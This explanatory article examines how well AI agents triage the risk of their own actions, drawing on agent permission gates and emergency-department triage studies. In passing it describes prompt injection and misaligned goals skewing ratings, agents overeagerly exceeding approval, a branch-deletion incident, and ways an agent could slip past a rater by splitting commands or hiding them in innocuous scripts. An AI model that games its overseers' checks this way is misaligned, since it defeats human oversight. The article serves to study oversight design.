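# How accurately AI agents can triage the risk of their own actions

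## What it means for an agent to triage its own actions

In self-triage, an AI agent assigns a risk level to its own actions. The term comes from emergency medicine, where a nurse sorts arriving patients by how soon each one needs care. Most of what an agent does, such as opening a file or searching a folder, needs no check, but a few things it might do, such as wiping a database or paying the wrong supplier, do need one. Under-triage, which is rating an action as less serious than it is, lets harmful actions go unchecked. Over-triage, which is rating an action as more serious than it is, wastes time and wears down the people who have to answer needless questions.

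### Agents, actions and gates

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after replying to a message, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the steps: the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to check with a person. For example, given photos of receipts from a business trip, an agent can transcribe each one, extract the amount and vendor, and file the claim in the company's expense system.

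A model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "run this command", that the software around the model carries out. An action is one tool call that the agent proposes or makes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the same unit because a company that sells access to a model sees individual calls from its customers and often cannot tell which of them belong to the same job. The drawback is that a rater who looks at one call at a time can miss a risk that comes from several calls together. For example, an agent could copy a password file into a scratch folder and then upload the folder, and each call would look routine on its own.

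Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that raise the risk of a failure: the stakes, how hard the result is to undo, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments, deletions and sent messages. Affordances describe the agent more than any one action. For a single action, authorization matters at least as much. For example, whether deleting a file is routine or an incident depends on whether the user asked for it.

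A gate is the step that lets an action run, blocks it or sends it to a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user chooses how strict the gate is. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode the agent can read files freely but needs approval for most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and in bypass mode nearly everything runs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts its gate at the edge of a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can work without asking. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a gate that can execute an action, ask a human or refuse. It asks a human when, for instance, a safety-critical detail is missing, the chain of authority is unclear, or the user could have meant any of several objects.

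### One command, two sets of facts

Programmers usually keep their code in git, a system that records every version of a project. A branch is a separate line of work within the project. It can be on one programmer's machine, on a server the team shares, or on both. Old branches pile up, and people occasionally delete them.

A user told an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the ones that looked old, and issued a command to delete every match. The case comes from Anthropic's internal log of agent incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company wants its gate to block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

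Suppose the pattern matches forty branches, and three of them hold the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work. The user was thinking only of the branches on their laptop. The deletion is dangerous, so "high risk" is the correct rating and "low risk" would be under-triage.

The identical command would be correctly rated "low risk" if, an hour earlier, the user had pasted in a list of these forty branches, confirmed that their contents were already part of the main code, and asked the agent to remove them from the server. An agent that rated the deletion "high risk" would have over-triaged it, and the user would have to confirm something they had already spelled out.

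A command's text alone therefore does not determine how risky it is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that a command that uploads code to a server can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and the reason affects whether the agent could have rated the action's risk correctly. One is an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared branch that the agent believes is its own. The same false belief will lead the agent to rate the deletion as low-risk. Another is overeagerness, where the agent has the facts right but goes beyond what the user would approve to finish the task. It could then rate the risk correctly and act anyway. The other two are prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and a misaligned model that pursues a goal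 of its own. In these cases, the attacker's instructions or the model's goal may distort the rating as well as the action.

### Reading the two error rates

Scoring a rater requires a reference label for each action, which is the risk level the scorer treats as correct. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and 10 of them have the reference label "dangerous". The gate follows the agent's ratings, and asking a person and refusing both count as stopping the action.

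| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Let through | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the gate lets through, here 2 of 10, or 20 percent. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it stops, here 9 of 90, or 10 percent. The base rate is the share of all actions that are in fact dangerous, here 10 of 100. The branch deletion that would destroy a colleague's work, rated low, is one of the 2 misses in the bottom left. The deletion that the user had spelled out, rated high, is one of the 9 false alarms at the top.

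The real base rate of dangerous actions is probably much lower than one in ten. Anthropic estimated in its autonomy study that 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from customers' agents were irreversible. Irreversible does not mean dangerous (an ordinary email to a customer counts as irreversible), but the figure gives a sense of scale. If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous and the rater's error rates stay the same, the rater still misses 2 of the 10 and stops 99 of the 990 harmless actions. The human reviewer then sees 107 requests, of which 8 are dangerous. That is about one in thirteen, compared with nearly one in two at the earlier base rate.

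Low base rates also make plain accuracy close to useless as a score. A rater that calls all of the 1,000 actions harmless is right 99 percent of the time but has a miss rate of 100 percent.

Most raters use more than two levels, so someone has to decide which levels stop an action. According to OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, one component of this open-source coding agent labels each action low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a separate policy sets the level at which the agent must ask for confirmation. The recommended baseline is to ask at high, with medium as the stricter setting. An agent that labels the dangerous branch deletion "medium" instead of "high" has under-triaged it under either policy, but the error becomes a miss only if the policy lets medium actions run. Lowering the threshold catches more of these errors but also stops more harmless actions.

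### Rating, acting and permission

The two error rates show whether an agent rates risk correctly, but not whether the rating changes what the agent does. An agent might write that deleting shared branches could destroy a colleague's work and then immediately delete them.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents in risky situations, scores an agent's recognition of risk separately from its action, so an agent can get the top score for recognition and still do the wrong thing. To score recognition, a judge model reads the agent's reasoning and places it on a four-level scale. At the first level, the agent shows no recognition of risk. At the second, it only describes a fact relevant to the risk ("these branches are on the server"). At the third, it treats that fact as a reason for concern ("these are shared, so I should ask"). At the fourth, it predicts a specific consequence ("anyone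 with unmerged work here will lose it").

Whether the rating should decide if the agent may proceed is a policy question that a score alone can't settle. The answer depends on how much harm a miss would do, what other checks follow the rating, and whether an attacker could persuade the agent to give a low rating. An agent with a 2 percent miss rate might be suitable for approving its own file edits but not its own payments. Reports about agents often confuse accuracy with permission, and treat a good score on a risk quiz as a reason to let the agent run unsupervised.

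### Distance between actor and rater

The rater of an action's risk can be closer to or further from the agent that produced the action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) defines the three closest arrangements, and the rest come from gates in use.

| Rater | How the rating comes about | What the rater has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, same reply | The agent writes the rating in the reply that contains the action | Everything the agent has read, and its own reasons |
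| The agent, later turn | A follow-up message asks the agent to rate what it just did or proposed | The same, with the action now part of its own record |
| Same model, fresh conversation | A new conversation presents the action as material to judge | Whatever the designer passes on |
| Another model | A different model judges the action | Whatever the designer passes on |
| Fixed rules | A program compares the action with a list of patterns | The text of the action |
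| A person | The gate shows the action and waits | The prompt, and what the person knows about the project |

Self-triage in the strict sense covers the two arrangements in which the agent rates its actions within its own conversation. It excludes a separate classifier, which is a model call outside that conversation, even if it uses the same model.

The closest rater has the most information and adds almost no overhead, but it shares the agent's misreadings and the pressure to finish. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue for separating the agent and rater roles because training optimizes the main agent to complete the task, which pushes it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. Text in the conversation can also influence a close rater. A sample program in the OpenHands documentation triggers a confirmation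 prompt by asking the agent to print "hello world" and mark the action as high risk. A similar instruction could get a risky action marked as low risk.

Moving the rater further from the agent removes some of that influence, but also some of the information. From the conversation, Claude Code's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue its case, for instance by insisting that a target is "definitely agent-owned". It also strips out tool results because hostile instructions tend to appear there. To make up for some of the loss, Anthropic has since given the classifier a few other facts, such as whether a repository is public and, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the repository's current status. In the branch example, the classifier would receive the words "clean up old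 branches", the delete command and perhaps some of those facts, but not the agent's listing of the branches. Fixed rules use even less information. A pattern that flags deletions on the server will always flag harmless and disastrous ones alike, and persuasion cannot change the result. A more distant rater is therefore not necessarily better or worse, and gates in use often combine several raters. Claude Code lets fixed rules pass file reads and edits inside the project, sends the rest to the classifier, and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

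Who wrote the action is separate from the rater's position. A test is on-policy if the model rates actions it has just produced, and off-policy if the actions come from another source. In an off-policy test, the tester can paste an action into the model's side of the conversation so that it looks like the model's own. Off-policy tests are easier to run, but a deployed agent that rates itself is always on-policy.

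### Too many actions to read

Agents need to triage the risk of their own actions because they take too many for a person to read each one carefully. In Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, each user message set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A typical session had about four such exchanges, or roughly forty actions. People also run several agents at once.

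A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests but doesn't eliminate them. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Anthropic describes developers being prompted for "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. These requests also slow the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input.

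People under this load stop reading, and users of Claude Code approve nearly every prompt they see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and attributes it to repeated requests that make review a reflex, and to reviewers coming to trust the machine's output over their own understanding. It can begin long before anything visibly fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems also erodes the skills that oversight needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawing on work at Google DeepMind, warns that attackers can exploit reviewers' fatigue by flooding them with requests or by giving a harmful request a harmless summary.

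Developers have responded partly by asking people better questions, such as whether a whole plan looks right before the agent starts, and partly by no longer asking them to make routine decisions. Codex can now send its approval requests to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Unless those users choose otherwise, a model now makes the first judgement about whether an action is safe.

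## What emergency triage teaches about the two errors and their costs

Emergency departments have sorted patients by urgency since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers have checked millions of these quick judgements against what later happened to the patients. Their studies show how often trained people misjudge risk, which way they tend to err, and what the consequences are. They also show that the same ratings can have a very low or very high error rate, depending on which patients the researchers count.

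### How a nurse assigns a level

About 94 percent of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale that runs from level 1 for the most urgent patients to level 5 for the least. Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), which covers the current version 5, gives the nurse four questions to work through in order.

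The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right away. Someone who is unresponsive or not breathing is level 1. Otherwise, the nurse asks whether the patient could easily get worse, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress. A yes to any of these means level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the patient will use before a doctor can admit, discharge or transfer them. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3. Blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids count as resources, while tablets and splints don't. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if an adult has a pulse above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has an oxygen saturation below 92 percent, since that patient may belong at a more urgent level.

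For example, a woman arrives with a cough and a fever. She is alert and looks stable, so the nurse initially rules out levels 1 and 2. The nurse expects her to need a blood test and a chest X-ray, which count as two kinds of resources and put her at level 3. But her pulse is 125, so the nurse may move her up to level 2.

The top two triage levels measure danger, while the other three mostly measure workload. If a nurse expects a patient to need one test and the patient needs two, that counts as under-triage, even though the patient may never have been in danger. Risk scales for agents can also mix danger with workload if "medium" sometimes means moderate harm and sometimes means a lot to check.

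*Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) gave nurses a rule of thumb for level 2, that a high-risk patient was one "you would put in your last open bed". Version 5 dropped this kind of wording because nurses in crowded departments had begun to rate patients by how many beds were free. The handbook also warns about colleagues who press the triage nurse to downgrade patients when the department is full. The level should reflect the patient's risk, and the department can then decide what to do about it. An agent's rating needs the same protection from the pressure to finish the task, because nobody at the gate can separate risk from convenience once the rating mixes them.

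### Five million visits checked against the records

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) scored nurses' ratings for 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in the Kaiser Permanente health system in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Most earlier studies had asked experts to judge a small number of charts or invented cases. To label millions of visits, five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules that infer a reference rating from the care each patient received.

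The rules depend on two groups of treatments. An immediate lifesaving intervention is a measure such as mechanical ventilation, a transfusion or admission to intensive care that happens within an hour of arrival. Critical interventions include all of these, most of the same measures when they happen later in the stay, and a second tier of urgent drugs.

| Level the nurse assigned | Under-triaged if the patient had | Over-triaged if the patient had |
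|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no higher level exists) | Fewer than two kinds of resources and no critical intervention |
| 2 | An immediate lifesaving intervention | Fewer than two kinds of resources |
| 3 | Any critical intervention | Fewer than two kinds of resources |
| 4 | More than one kind of resource, any intervention on the panel's list, or admission to hospital | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, any intervention on the panel's list, or admission to hospital | (no lower level exists) |

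The panel refined these rules on more than 400 records. Pairs of clinicians then judged another 200 without seeing the computer's answer, and they agreed with the computer 96 percent of the time. The disagreements involved things that records capture poorly, such as pain, long consultations and psychosocial problems.

By these rules, nurses rated 67.8 percent of patients correctly, 28.9 percent too high and 3.3 percent too low. Sax and colleagues call about a third of the under-triages, 57,794 visits, "meaningful", mainly because a patient at level 3 or 4 went on to need a critical intervention. These included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs and patients at level 3 with septic shock who needed a breathing tube. About a quarter of the over-triages were also meaningful, because the nurse chose level 2 or 3 and the patient used no resources.

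The labels use facts that emerged after triage, so a patient who deteriorated without warning counts as the nurse's error. They are also sensitive to single entries in the rules. Among level 3 patients whose under-triage came from a second-tier drug, half had received concentrated dextrose, a treatment for low blood sugar. Moving that one drug to another tier would remove thousands of errors. The nurse's rating can also influence the label. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that the triage level affects which resources physicians use and whom they admit. A healthy patient rated level 3 may get two tests because of that rating, which then make the rating look correct. The true rate of over-triage could therefore be higher than 28.9 percent.

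### What the 3.3 percent leaves out

An under-triage rate of 3.3 percent sounds low, but its denominator is all visits, and most of those patients were never at risk of a serious under-triage. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses gave level 1 or 2 to 65.9 percent. This figure is the sensitivity, the share of serious cases that a rater catches. The other 34.1 percent, about a third, went to level 3 or below. Sax and colleagues' data give at least four answers to the question of how often nurses rated patients too low:

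| Error counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any rating that was too low | All visits | 3.3% |
| Level 3, 4 or 5 | Patients who needed a critical intervention | 34.1% |
| Any level below 1 | Patients who needed an immediate lifesaving intervention | 60.9% |
| Level 3, 4 or 5 | Patients who needed an immediate lifesaving intervention | 14.1% |

Most of the patients in the 60.9 percent were placed at level 2, one step too low but still near the front of the queue, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The 34.1 percent is the closest to a miss rate as defined for agents.

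The first two rates differ so much because critical illness is rare. The published figures imply that around 165,000 of the 5.3 million visits, or about 3 percent, involved a critical intervention. Even if nurses had missed all of these patients, the misses would have made up only about 3 percent of visits. The figures also imply that only about one in nine patients at levels 1 and 2 needed a critical intervention.

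Dangerous actions are probably rarer among an agent's actions than critical illness is among emergency patients, so the distortion can be worse. A developer might truthfully report that only 0.1 percent of all actions were dangerous ones the gate missed. But if 0.1 percent of the agent's actions were dangerous, the gate stopped none of them. A reader needs to know how many dangerous actions there were and how many the gate stopped.

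Other studies of the index found somewhat higher sensitivity. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and found a sensitivity of about 82 percent, both for patients who died soon after triage and for those who went to intensive care. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 46 to 100 percent. Sax and colleagues judged triage against a list of treatments instead of death or intensive care, which may explain part of the gap. Wandl and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted standard for who truly needed urgent care.

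A count of triage errors can leave out some of the misses. In *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center*, Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita (2026) found that 23.4 percent of the badly injured children who reached their intensive care unit met the criteria for under-triage. The data exclude children who died before arrival or were never transferred. Similarly, people who review only the actions that an agent's gate stopped can find false alarms but no misses. To estimate the miss rate, they also have to review a sample of the actions that went through.

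### Error rates change with the patient

Triage with the same scale in the same departments was much less accurate for children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied automated rules of the same kind to 1,016,816 visits by children to the 21 Kaiser departments. Nurses rated 34.1 percent correctly, 58.5 percent too high and 7.4 percent too low. Both errors were about twice as common as among adults. Extra caution can't be the whole explanation, because it would increase over-triage but reduce under-triage.

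Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found similar rates in 74,564 visits by children with behavioral health problems, with 57 percent overtriaged and 8 percent undertriaged. A summary by the emergency medicine education site ALiEM, *mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, adds that 83.5 percent of the visits were rated level 2. When so many patients get the same level, the rating hardly helps staff decide whom to see first, and an agent that marks five of every six commands "high" has the same problem.

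Triage errors are also more common in some groups than in others. In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, Hispanic children had 46 percent higher odds of under-triage than non-Hispanic White children, after adjustment for clinical differences. In Sax and colleagues' data, Black adults had an 18.5 percent higher risk of under-triage than White adults and a 4.6 percent higher risk of over-triage. For an agent, the natural groups are kinds of action. A single miss rate across file edits, payments and database commands could hide a high miss rate for payments.

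A level can also carry different risks for different people. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) covers 418,025 emergency stays at one American hospital. Patients aged 80 and over died or went to intensive care about twice as often as patients aged 18 to 64 at the same levels. The scale was also worse at ranking the older patients by risk, with a discrimination score of 0.754, compared with 0.818 for the younger group (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A hospital that sends every level 3 patient to the waiting room therefore accepts about twice the risk for patients aged 80 and over as for those aged 18 to 64.

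Version 5 may do better, but the study by Sax and colleagues and the study of a million children both cover version 4, and both recommend testing version 5. The new version addresses known errors by removing the language about beds, putting more weight on abnormal vital signs, and adding material on bias. According to the handbook, studies of earlier versions found that nurses chose the right level 59 percent of the time, and only about 43 percent of the time at the question that decides level 2.

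### What each error costs

Under-triaged patients wait longer for treatment, and a patient at triage level 3 often waits hours. Hinson and colleagues list treatments that crowded emergency departments deliver late, including clot-dissolving drugs, antibiotics and asthma medication, and argue that under-triaged patients are the most exposed to these delays.

Hinson and colleagues studied 96,071 adult visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. A nurse rated each patient on arrival, and the treating physician rated the same patient again at the end of the visit, knowing how it had gone. The study merged the five levels into three, because a mistake between levels 4 and 5 barely changes a patient's care, while a mistake between 3 and 4 sends the patient to a different area. Of the patients whom nurses had placed in the lowest tier, 18.4 percent belonged in a higher one. These patients were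 more likely to be admitted, to need an emergency procedure or to die than patients who belonged in the lowest tier. This confirms that they were sicker than their rating indicated, but it doesn't show how much harm the rating did, because sicker patients do worse however they are rated.

Over-triage mostly harms other people. The patient who gets a bed too soon is fine, but someone else waits longer. Wandl and colleagues cite a study by Richardson in which patients admitted through the emergency department during crowded periods had a 34 percent higher risk of dying in hospital within ten days than patients admitted at quieter times. Crowding has many causes, and over-triage accounts for an unknown part of it, but over-triage can still contribute to deaths. An agent's needless approval requests do similar harm by using up the reviewer's attention.

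### Why trauma systems accept so many false alarms

Ambulance crews triage injured people when they decide whether to take them to a specialized trauma center or an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) defines under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients who go to ordinary hospitals, and over-triage as the percentage of patients with minor or moderate injuries who go to trauma centers. Because each rate is a percentage of all patients with that severity of injury, under-triage corresponds to a gate's miss rate and over-triage to its false-alarm rate.

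The targets are at most 5 percent under-triage and at most 35 percent over-triage. The limit on under-triage is stricter because under-triage does more harm. In one large study, seriously injured adults were 20 percent less likely to die in hospital, and 25 percent less likely to die within a year, if they went to a top-level trauma center instead of an ordinary hospital. An unnecessary trip to a trauma center takes up scarce staff and beds, but the patient still gets good care.

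Actual triage performance is nearly the reverse of the targets, so setting targets that favor false alarms over misses evidently doesn't make people follow them. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found over-triage of 12 to 31 percent, which is within the target limit, and under-triage of 14 to 34 percent, which is far above the limit for that error. About half of seriously injured older adults in the United States are treated outside trauma centers.

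The American College of Surgeons, which evaluates trauma centers, requires each center to audit the over- and under-triage rates of its rules for calling in the trauma team. This requirement, in *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), sets no numerical limit for either rate. Centers must also tell ambulance services how accurate their triage was. The July 2025 revision of these standards still applies, and a new edition released in October 2026 takes effect in October 2027.

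The information available at the scene can be too limited to meet both field-triage targets at once. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* (2026) tested a Swedish model that predicts injury severity on records from Norway's trauma registry. Actual triage in those records had 56.0 percent under-triage and 30.6 percent over-triage. The model had 61.0 percent over-triage when its threshold was low enough to cut under-triage to 5.0 percent, and 16.8 percent under-triage when the threshold was high enough to hold over-triage at 35.0 percent. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better rater or better information can reduce both.

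### When patients rate themselves

Patients also judge their own urgency, first when they decide whether to go to hospital. This makes them the closest human parallel to an agent that rates its own actions. Wandl and colleagues note that many people go to emergency departments with low-urgency problems. For the hospital this is over-triage, but it may be a sensible choice for a worried person with no medical training.

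After a patient arrives, a nurse using the ESI considers the patient's own view but decides the level. The rule for pain has become stricter. Version 4 defined severe pain by "clinical observation and/or" a patient's rating of at least 7 out of 10, so the rating alone could be enough. Version 5 relies on the patient's report but requires the nurse's observation to corroborate it.

Self-ratings do seem to contain information that nurses overlook. In Hinson and colleagues' study, compared with patients in moderate pain, those who rated their pain 8 or higher had 23 percent higher odds of being under-triaged to level 3, and those in mild pain had 19 percent lower odds. These comparisons adjust for age, vital signs, main complaint and time of arrival. The physicians who set the reference level could probably see the pain scores too, which might explain part of the effect.

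Nurses also seem to struggle when a patient can't describe the problem. In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, the odds of over-triage were more than four times as high for children aged 5 to 9 as for those aged 10 to 14. ALiEM suggests that younger children may be less able to communicate their symptoms and needs.

A sincere self-rating can still be badly wrong. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* (VatanKhah, Malekzadeh and colleagues, 2024) notes that about a third of people having a heart attack have no chest pain. One of them could honestly report feeling more or less all right. Similarly, an agent with a false belief about who owns a branch can sincerely give a wrong risk rating.

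The parallel is limited because nurses using the ESI ask patients about pain and symptoms but never ask them to pick a level, so these findings concern one input to a rating. The incentives also differ. Patients who exaggerate get seen sooner, so nurses have reason to check high ratings, whereas an agent is delayed when it rates its action "high", so a gate has more reason to check low ratings.

### When a stop is worth its cost

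The trauma targets are based on a judgement about how bad one error is relative to the other, which can be written as a formula. Let M be the harm done by a miss, when a dangerous action goes through. Let F be the time and attention lost to a false alarm, when the gate stops a harmless action. Let p be the probability that a particular action is dangerous.

Letting the action run has an expected cost of p × M. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because a stop is wasted only if the action was harmless. Stopping is cheaper when

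(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a dangerous action is as bad as stopping a safe one, the gate should stop actions that are more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should stop any action with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous.

In the earlier branch example, suppose the user needs one minute to confirm the deletion, and a wrong deletion would set a colleague back two working days, or 960 minutes. The threshold for asking is then 1/961, or about 0.1 percent, so an agent that is 99.5 percent sure that nobody needs the branches should still ask. If the user could undo a change in two minutes, the threshold is 1/3, and the agent should go ahead unless it has real doubts. An agent that uses one threshold for all actions will therefore ask too often when mistakes are easy to fix, too rarely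 when they are hard to fix, or both.

The formula assumes that every stop prevents the harm. If the reviewer catches only a fraction r of the dangerous actions, the threshold becomes F / (F + r × M). When the reviewer approves half of the dangerous actions, each stop prevents half as much harm on average, so the threshold nearly doubles if M is much larger than F. Stopping has no benefit if the reviewer approves every request.

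### Two raters compared

The relative harm of the two errors can also determine which of two raters is better. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Rater A misses 10 percent of the dangerous actions and stops 10 percent of the harmless ones. Rater B misses 30 percent and stops 1 percent.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions let through | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 999 | about 100 |
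| Requests the reviewer sees | 1,008 | about 107 |
| Dangerous requests among them | 1 in 112 | about 1 in 15 |
| Plain accuracy | 90% | 99% |

Rater A's errors add up to M + 999F and rater B's to 3M + 100F. Choosing A avoids two misses but adds 899 false stops, so A is better only if a miss does more harm than about 450 false stops. If each false stop takes one minute, that is seven and a half hours, or about a day's work. Rater A is therefore better if a typical miss loses more than that, as deleting a customer database would, and rater B is better if a typical miss takes an hour to repair.

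If a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a false stop, the best policy is to have no gate, not even B. Checking every action is best if a miss is more than about 9,000 times as bad.

The break-even point of 450 depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous instead of 10, A avoids 20 misses but makes 891 more false stops, and the break-even point falls to about 45. So a rater that is too cautious for everyday coding could be right for an agent that works mostly in a production database.

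These calculations also assume a reviewer who never tires, which favors A. Someone who has to read 1,008 requests to find 9 dangerous ones will probably overlook some. If the reviewer approves two of the nine, A's total rises to 3 misses, the same as B's with a perfect reviewer, and A still has about 900 more false stops.

VatanKhah and colleagues' study allows the same calculation with real patients. They compared the ESI with SINEH, a specialized scale, on 145 people with chest pain or breathlessness, 44 of whom went on to intensive or cardiac care. The ESI missed 2 of the 44 and gave an urgent level to 95 of the other 101. SINEH, which adds measurements such as exhaled carbon dioxide and a rapid blood test for heart damage, missed 6 and gave 37 false alarms. Choosing the ESI avoids 4 misses but adds 58 false alarms, so it is the better scale only if a miss is more than about 15 times as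 bad as a false alarm. Many doctors would accept that trade-off for a possible heart attack. With so few patients, however, the difference in misses could be due to chance.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Unlike a triage nurse, who can only move a heart attack patient up the queue, an agent can change the action it is rating. If it recognizes that a deletion is dangerous, it can back up the branches first or delete only the ones whose contents are already in the main code. A good risk rating can therefore lead the agent to remove the risk before anyone needs to review it. A test that scores only the rating doesn't measure this benefit, and the cost formula leaves it out because it allows only two responses.

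The same freedom creates a problem that triage nurses don't have. Triage rules don't change a patient's illness, but an agent trying to finish a task can look for a version of the action that gets a lower rating. It might delete the branches one at a time, or put the delete command inside a script with a harmless name. Error rates from a fixed set of actions won't reveal this, because those actions don't change in response to the rater.

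A nurse's triage mistake is also unrelated to what made the patient ill, whereas an agent often misjudges an action's risk for the same reason it chose the action. An agent could therefore rate other agents' actions well and still be poor at spotting its own worst ones.

Finally, a hospital has further chances to catch a triage error. Wandl and colleagues stress that triage is never the final basis for sending a patient home, and that missing one in five critically ill patients would be "clearly an unacceptable rate" if nothing came after triage. A patient at level 4 still sees a clinician, and a nurse can raise the level if the patient gets worse in the waiting room. But a command that a gate lets through usually runs within seconds, so a miss rate that is tolerable in an emergency department can be far too high for an agent whose deletions and payments nobody can reverse.

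## Writing risk levels and checking that raters agree on them

To count the dangerous actions an agent misses, researchers must first decide which actions are dangerous. Triage nurses have a handbook for rating how urgent a case is, but there is no common scale for the risk of agents' actions. Research groups therefore write their own scales, which can differ widely.

Different risk scales can reasonably give the same action different ratings, as they do for an ordinary email to a customer. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, rate sending email as moderate, the middle of three levels, because it can hurt the user's reputation but doesn't directly lose money or injure anyone. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call it compensable, the third of four classes, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and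 Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put it in the highest of five classes because nobody can make the customer forget what it said. The first scale measures how bad the result could be, while the other two measure whether it can be undone and define undoing differently.

### Five kinds of risk in one number

Most scales for agent actions draw on some mix of five properties. Severity is how much harm the action could do, and reversibility is how fully someone could undo it. Scope is how much the action affects or how much authority it uses. Data sensitivity is how private the information is, and authorization is whether the user allowed the action. An action can be risky on one of these and harmless on the rest:

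| Action | Why it is risky | What would make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing 300 customers the new opening hours | Nobody can unsend the emails if the hours are wrong | Showing the user a draft |
| Taking an online shop down for an update | The shop loses sales until it is back, although one command restores it | Waiting until night |
| Reading a colleague's medical leave records | The data is private, although reading changes nothing | Keeping the data out of later messages |
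| Correcting one address with an administrator's password | The password also opens every other record | Using the ordinary address form |
| Deleting branches that the user may not have meant | The user may not have allowed it | Asking which branches |

A rater with a single scale might call all five actions "medium". The designer of a gate would then know that each action needs some care, but not which precaution would help. A backup doesn't keep the medical records private, and asking the user "are you sure?" doesn't limit what the administrator's password gives access to.

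Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, use a single scale of this kind. Their system picks a few tools out of thousands to offer an agent for a task and tries to leave out needlessly risky ones. Level 1 covers read-only tools with no sensitive access, and level 2 covers minor reversible actions or personal data that isn't sensitive. Level 3 is "sensitive data access or persistent writes", so a tool that reads health records can share a level with one that saves a file. Level 4 groups irreversible actions with security controls and system-level permissions. Level 5 is for large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy.

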